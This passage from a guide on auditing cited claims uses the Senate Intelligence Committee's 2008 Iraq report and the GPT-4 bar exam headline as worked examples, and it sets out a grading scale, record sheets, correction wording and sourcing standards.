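Both sides quoted the committee selectively. It concluded that officials' statements on nuclear weapons were generally substantiated but did not convey the agencies' disagreements. The columnist Fred Hiatt, in *Report complicates ‘Bush Lied’ mantra*, quotes only the first part of that conclusion. The Senate Democratic Caucus' *Senate Intelligence Committee Report Confirms Bush Administration Spun the Truth* (2008) uses the second part as a heading and omits the first.

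Hiatt also writes that the committee could complain only of "implications" and impressions in the administration's claims about al-Qaeda. The committee in fact wrote "statements and implications", and found that the intelligence did not substantiate claims of a partnership. Hiatt mentions the section on Saddam Hussein's intentions but omits that it contains the grade "contradicted". But he is right that Rockefeller's summary was harsher than the grades. Rockefeller told reporters that the administration had "led the nation into war under false pretenses", which is hard to reconcile with a report that makes no judgement about motive.

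Behreandt quotes the conclusions at greater length, but an ellipsis in one of them probably replaces a condition. As he quotes it, statements about Iraq's production of chemical weapons did not reflect the agencies' uncertainty. Rockefeller limits this finding to statements that Bush and Cheney made before the October 2002 Estimate. The Estimate was firmer about chemical production than earlier assessments, so a later statement might have received a better grade.

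Gertz (2008), writing for the progressive watchdog Media Matters, points out that CNN and Fox News correspondents reported Republicans' attacks on the audit without mentioning that two Republican senators, Chuck Hagel and Olympia Snowe, had endorsed it. A hurried reader would not have learned who supported the audit from the Senate Intelligence Committee's own website, which lists two conflicting press releases from that day. One calls the committee's reports "bipartisan", and the other, from the vice chairman, Christopher Bond, calls the work "political theatre".

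### Objections to the audit

Bond and three other Republicans signed a minority view. They objected first to the choice of statements. The committee had left out statements by members of Congress, many of whom, including Rockefeller, had described the threat in similar terms. It also declined to review Clinton administration statements that Republicans had submitted. In 2002 Rockefeller had spoken of "unmistakable evidence" that Saddam Hussein was working aggressively to develop nuclear weapons.

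Rockefeller answered that members of Congress had less authority than the president and less access to intelligence. They did not get the daily briefings, for example, and received the October Estimate only three days before the Senate expected to vote. He also argued that older statements and statements by junior officials were less central to the decision to go to war.

These are good reasons for studying the five speeches first, but the minority has a point about the scope. In 2004 the committee had unanimously agreed to examine officials' statements made "between the Gulf War period and the commencement of Operation Iraqi Freedom". The Gulf War was in 1991, so that period includes all of Bill Clinton's presidency. The committee answered a narrower question than it had set itself, and the narrower scope happened to leave out the majority's own party. The case for including members of Congress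 is weaker, since the agreed question was about government officials.

The minority also complained that the committee gave officials no chance to respond. Rockefeller did not answer this complaint in his speech to the Senate. Hearing from officials could have changed the grades, because the committee compared the speeches only with finished intelligence documents, and an official might have been able to point to a briefing or a raw report that substantiated a claim. For statements on post-war Iraq, the committee itself acknowledged that policymakers had many other sources of information that it had not explored.

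Republicans told reporters that Rumsfeld's comments in particular had been distorted. He had said that not all of Iraq's known facilities were vulnerable from the air and, in the next sentence, that a good many were underground. The committee's paraphrase joins the two claims, which is the natural way to read him. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the committee, said that no agency claimed to know where any such underground sites were. But an auditor who grades the exact words instead of a paraphrase avoids the dispute.

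The third objection was partisanship. The minority called it a "majority-only written report" and said they had been excluded from preparing it. The majority replied that the committee had approved it 10 to 5, with Hagel and Snowe joining the eight Democrats. These two are the best witnesses because they voted for the report and still criticised how it was made. They wrote that every member had enough time to comment and that more than half of the 165 proposed amendments were resolved or withdrawn. But members never got to vote on the rest, some of which Hagel and Snowe would probably have supported.

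The minority's case was also somewhat inconsistent. Bond and his colleagues called the report a waste of time, but according to Hiatt they also claimed it essentially proved them right, because the committee had found so many statements substantiated.

Prados has a different criticism: he thinks the committee was too kind. He argues that the administration pressed the agencies for the intelligence it then used to support its speeches. Cheney questioned his CIA briefers aggressively and visited the agency's headquarters almost a dozen times. If officials shape a source and then cite it, their claim can match the source perfectly but gain no independent support from it. How far this happened with Iraq is disputed. Earlier inquiries found no political pressure on the analysts' judgements, though Prados notes that they also described cases suggesting otherwise. The same problem can arise if an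 AI company cites an outside review whose terms it set.

### What to copy and what to avoid

The committee's best decisions were to quote the statements, compare them only with intelligence available at the time, and keep its grades separate from any judgment of motives. Anyone auditing a report on AI can do the same on a small scale.

The committee's worst mistake, which it made repeatedly, was giving one verdict to a whole group of statements. If a section quotes 20 claims and the committee finds them "generally substantiated", readers can't tell which ones failed. In September 2002, for example, Cheney said on television that he knew "with absolute certainty" that Iraq was buying equipment to enrich uranium, and the committee gave that claim the same verdict as much milder statements. An auditor should grade each claim separately and then count the grades.

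Auditors should also publish how they chose the claims and send their draft findings to the writer before releasing them. Any auditor with a stake in the result should disclose it or let someone else do the grading. The summary must not be harsher or more lenient than the grades, because most people will read only the summary.

### A grading scale and a record sheet

The committee's grades can be adapted to ordinary citations by adding one for wrong details and one for sources that the auditor couldn't check.

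| Grade | When to use it | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The passage matches the claim, including its limits | None |
| Silent on a caveat | The finding is there, but the writer left out a doubt, dissent or condition | Major if the claim fails without the caveat, otherwise minor |
| Wrong in a detail | A name, number or description is wrong, but the claim stands | Minor |
| Not supported | Nothing in the source establishes the claim | Major |
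| Contradicted | The source gives evidence against the claim | Major |
| Not checked | The auditor couldn't get the source, or the passage is redacted | Unknown |

A citation marked "not checked" should never count as an error or a success. If an auditor sets out to check 20 citations but can't open the sources for four of them, the error rate is the share of errors among the other 16.

The grade is only useful if someone else can repeat the comparison, so the auditor should fill in a short record for every claim. The example below is a headline about GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in March 2023. The headline, from John Koetsier's article in Forbes, is *GPT-4 Beats 90% Of Lawyers Trying To Pass The Bar*, and the source is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

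| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, word for word | "GPT-4 Beats 90% Of Lawyers Trying To Pass The Bar" |
| Where the claim appears | Forbes, headline |
| Passage in the source | GPT-4 passed "a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers" |
| Location in the source | Abstract; also the table of exam results, which gives 298 out of 400 and "~90th" percentile |
| Dates | Article and source: March 2023. Later study: 2024 |
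| Grade | Wrong in a detail |
| Reason | The source compares GPT-4 with people taking the exam, most of whom are not yet lawyers. The headline also drops "simulated" and "around" |
| Later findings | The percentile depends heavily on which test takers one compares GPT-4 with |
| Does the conclusion depend on it? | Yes, if the writer concludes that GPT-4 is better than most lawyers |

The milder grade is fairer because the words "trying to pass the bar" show that Koetsier meant candidates. Another auditor might still grade the headline "not supported" because it is about lawyers and the source is not. Two people grading the same claims separately would find such differences quickly, and they should keep both reasons on the sheet even after agreeing on a grade.

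The row for later findings serves the same purpose as the Senate committee's account of what investigators learned after the war. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Eric Martínez, 2024) found that GPT-4's score of 298 is near the 90th percentile among people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many February test-takers had failed the previous July, and as a group they score well below candidates in general. GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile among July test-takers, and Martínez estimated that it was at about the 48th among those who passed. None of this was available to Koetsier, so it doesn't affect the grade, but it does affect what a writer can claim now.

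### How to word a correction

A corrected claim should change as little as possible and use the source's own verb. Cheney said in September 2002 that Saddam Hussein "has reconstituted his nuclear program". According to the committee, some agencies believed at that time that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, while others disagreed or doubted the evidence. A corrected version could read:

Some US intelligence agencies believe that Saddam Hussein is rebuilding his nuclear weapons programme, but others disagree or doubt the evidence.

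It is about twenty words long and would have fitted easily into a television interview. It is also less persuasive, which may be why officials seldom spoke that way.

The bar exam claim could become:

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the top 10% of test takers. A later study estimated that the score was below the 69th percentile of July test takers, and about the 48th percentile of those who passed.

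A correction needs the same checks as the original claim, because it is easy to overcorrect. For example, someone correcting the error might write that "GPT-4 did worse than most lawyers on the bar exam". That claim relies on the 48th percentile alone, treats an estimate as a measurement and compares GPT-4 with a group that OpenAI never mentioned.

### Whom to contact

An auditor should write to the citing author first, because the author can fix a web page in minutes and may know of a passage the auditor missed. If that fails, the auditor should contact whoever published the text, such as a newspaper's corrections desk, a journal's editor, or the department or organisation named on an official report. If it isn't clear what the source means, the auditor should ask its authors before accusing anyone of misreading it.

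A message asking for a correction should contain the claim, the source passage with its page number, and a proposed replacement. Wording such as "Your article gives X, but page 12 of the report gives Y" is hard to dispute and easy to act on. The message should leave out any theory of why the error happened, because a writer accused of dishonesty will argue about the accusation.

Anyone who reports an error should ask for a dated note next to the corrected text that explains what changed. Without one, people who quoted the old version look as if they invented it. Medical journals that follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors publish a separate notice that lists the changes and cites the original article. Such notes matter most for documents that many people download. The IPCC, for example, should not have left its glacier paragraph without a warning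 for weeks after admitting the mistake in it.

Correcting one document does not correct the others that copied from it. An auditor who has traced a citation chain already has a list of those copies and can send each author the same short message, starting with the most-cited document. If nobody replies, the auditor can publish the record sheet with the date of each message and a note that it went unanswered.

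### When an error changes the conclusion

To find out whether an error matters, put the corrected claim into the argument and read it again. The same error can be fatal to one conclusion and harmless to another. Here are three conclusions that a writer might draw from GPT-4's bar exam score:

| Conclusion | After the correction |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 could pass the bar exam | It still stands, since 298 is above the pass mark wherever this exam is used. Martínez questioned how the essays were graded, though, so the score itself may be wrong |
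| GPT-4 did better on the exam than most people who pass it | It no longer stands, since GPT-4 was near the middle of that group |
| GPT-4 could do most of a lawyer's work | It never followed, even from the 90th percentile, because an exam tests only part of the job |

The third conclusion rests on a bad argument, so correcting the number does little to fix it. If an auditor reports only the wrong percentile, the writer can correct it and leave the argument unchanged.

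A single error in a background claim seldom changes a conclusion, but the direction of several errors can matter. If a brief has five minor errors and all five make AI look more dangerous, the writer probably read the sources with a conclusion in mind, and the unchecked citations deserve less trust. Errors in random directions suggest haste. But chance alone would put all five errors on the same side about one time in 16, so the pattern is a reason to check more citations, not proof of bias.

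A wrong founding date for an AI company would not undermine the brief's case for testing AI models. An auditor who finds such an error should report that it makes no difference to the conclusion, because people who dislike a conclusion often treat one wrong citation as a refutation of it.

### Rules that make later checking possible

An audit is much easier if the writers recorded where their claims came from. US intelligence agencies have rules for this in two directives, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015.

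Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain how uncertain they are and why, and distinguish intelligence information from their own assumptions and judgements. They must also consider alternative explanations and tell readers when a judgement differs from an earlier one. The lost caveats and blurred dissents that the Carnegie Endowment found in the white paper would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

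The directive also assigns fixed ranges to probability words. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" means 80% to 95%, and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. Someone checking a newspaper's version of an assessment can therefore tell that "will probably" fairly renders "likely" and that "will almost certainly" does not.

Analysts are not allowed to put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence. The two are easy to mix up, although probability describes the event and confidence describes the evidence. Analysts with few sources can judge an attack unlikely and have low confidence in that judgement. A reader who saw "low confidence" and "unlikely" together might take both to mean that no attack was coming.

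Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite their sources in endnotes, so that a reader with the right clearance can find the original report. Analysts also add a short description of anything that affects a source's credibility, such as how the source got the information. Directive 203 strongly encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together, including which ones the main judgements depend on. An auditor could use this summary to decide which citations to check first.

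Some of the intelligence on Iraq came from defectors linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Prados writes that the agencies avoided saying that these sources were connected with the group, so readers of the reports could not allow for its interest in an invasion.

The way a document describes a source can also mislead readers. In 2002 the CIA sent a retired ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to look into a report that Iraq was buying uranium there. He correctly found no substance to it, but the CIA's account of his trip gave readers a reason to discount his finding by describing him as a contact without "an established reporting record". According to Prados, Wilson had already carried out a mission for the agency and had been the senior American diplomat in Baghdad before the first Gulf War.

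The directives apply to the agencies' analysis, not to politicians' speeches, so they would not have stopped most of what the Senate committee criticised, but they would have made it easier to catch. AI developers could adopt similar rules for system cards by defining words such as "unlikely", separating test results from judgements, and listing the tests on which each safety claim depends. Outsiders could then start an audit from the developer's own list instead of reconstructing it.
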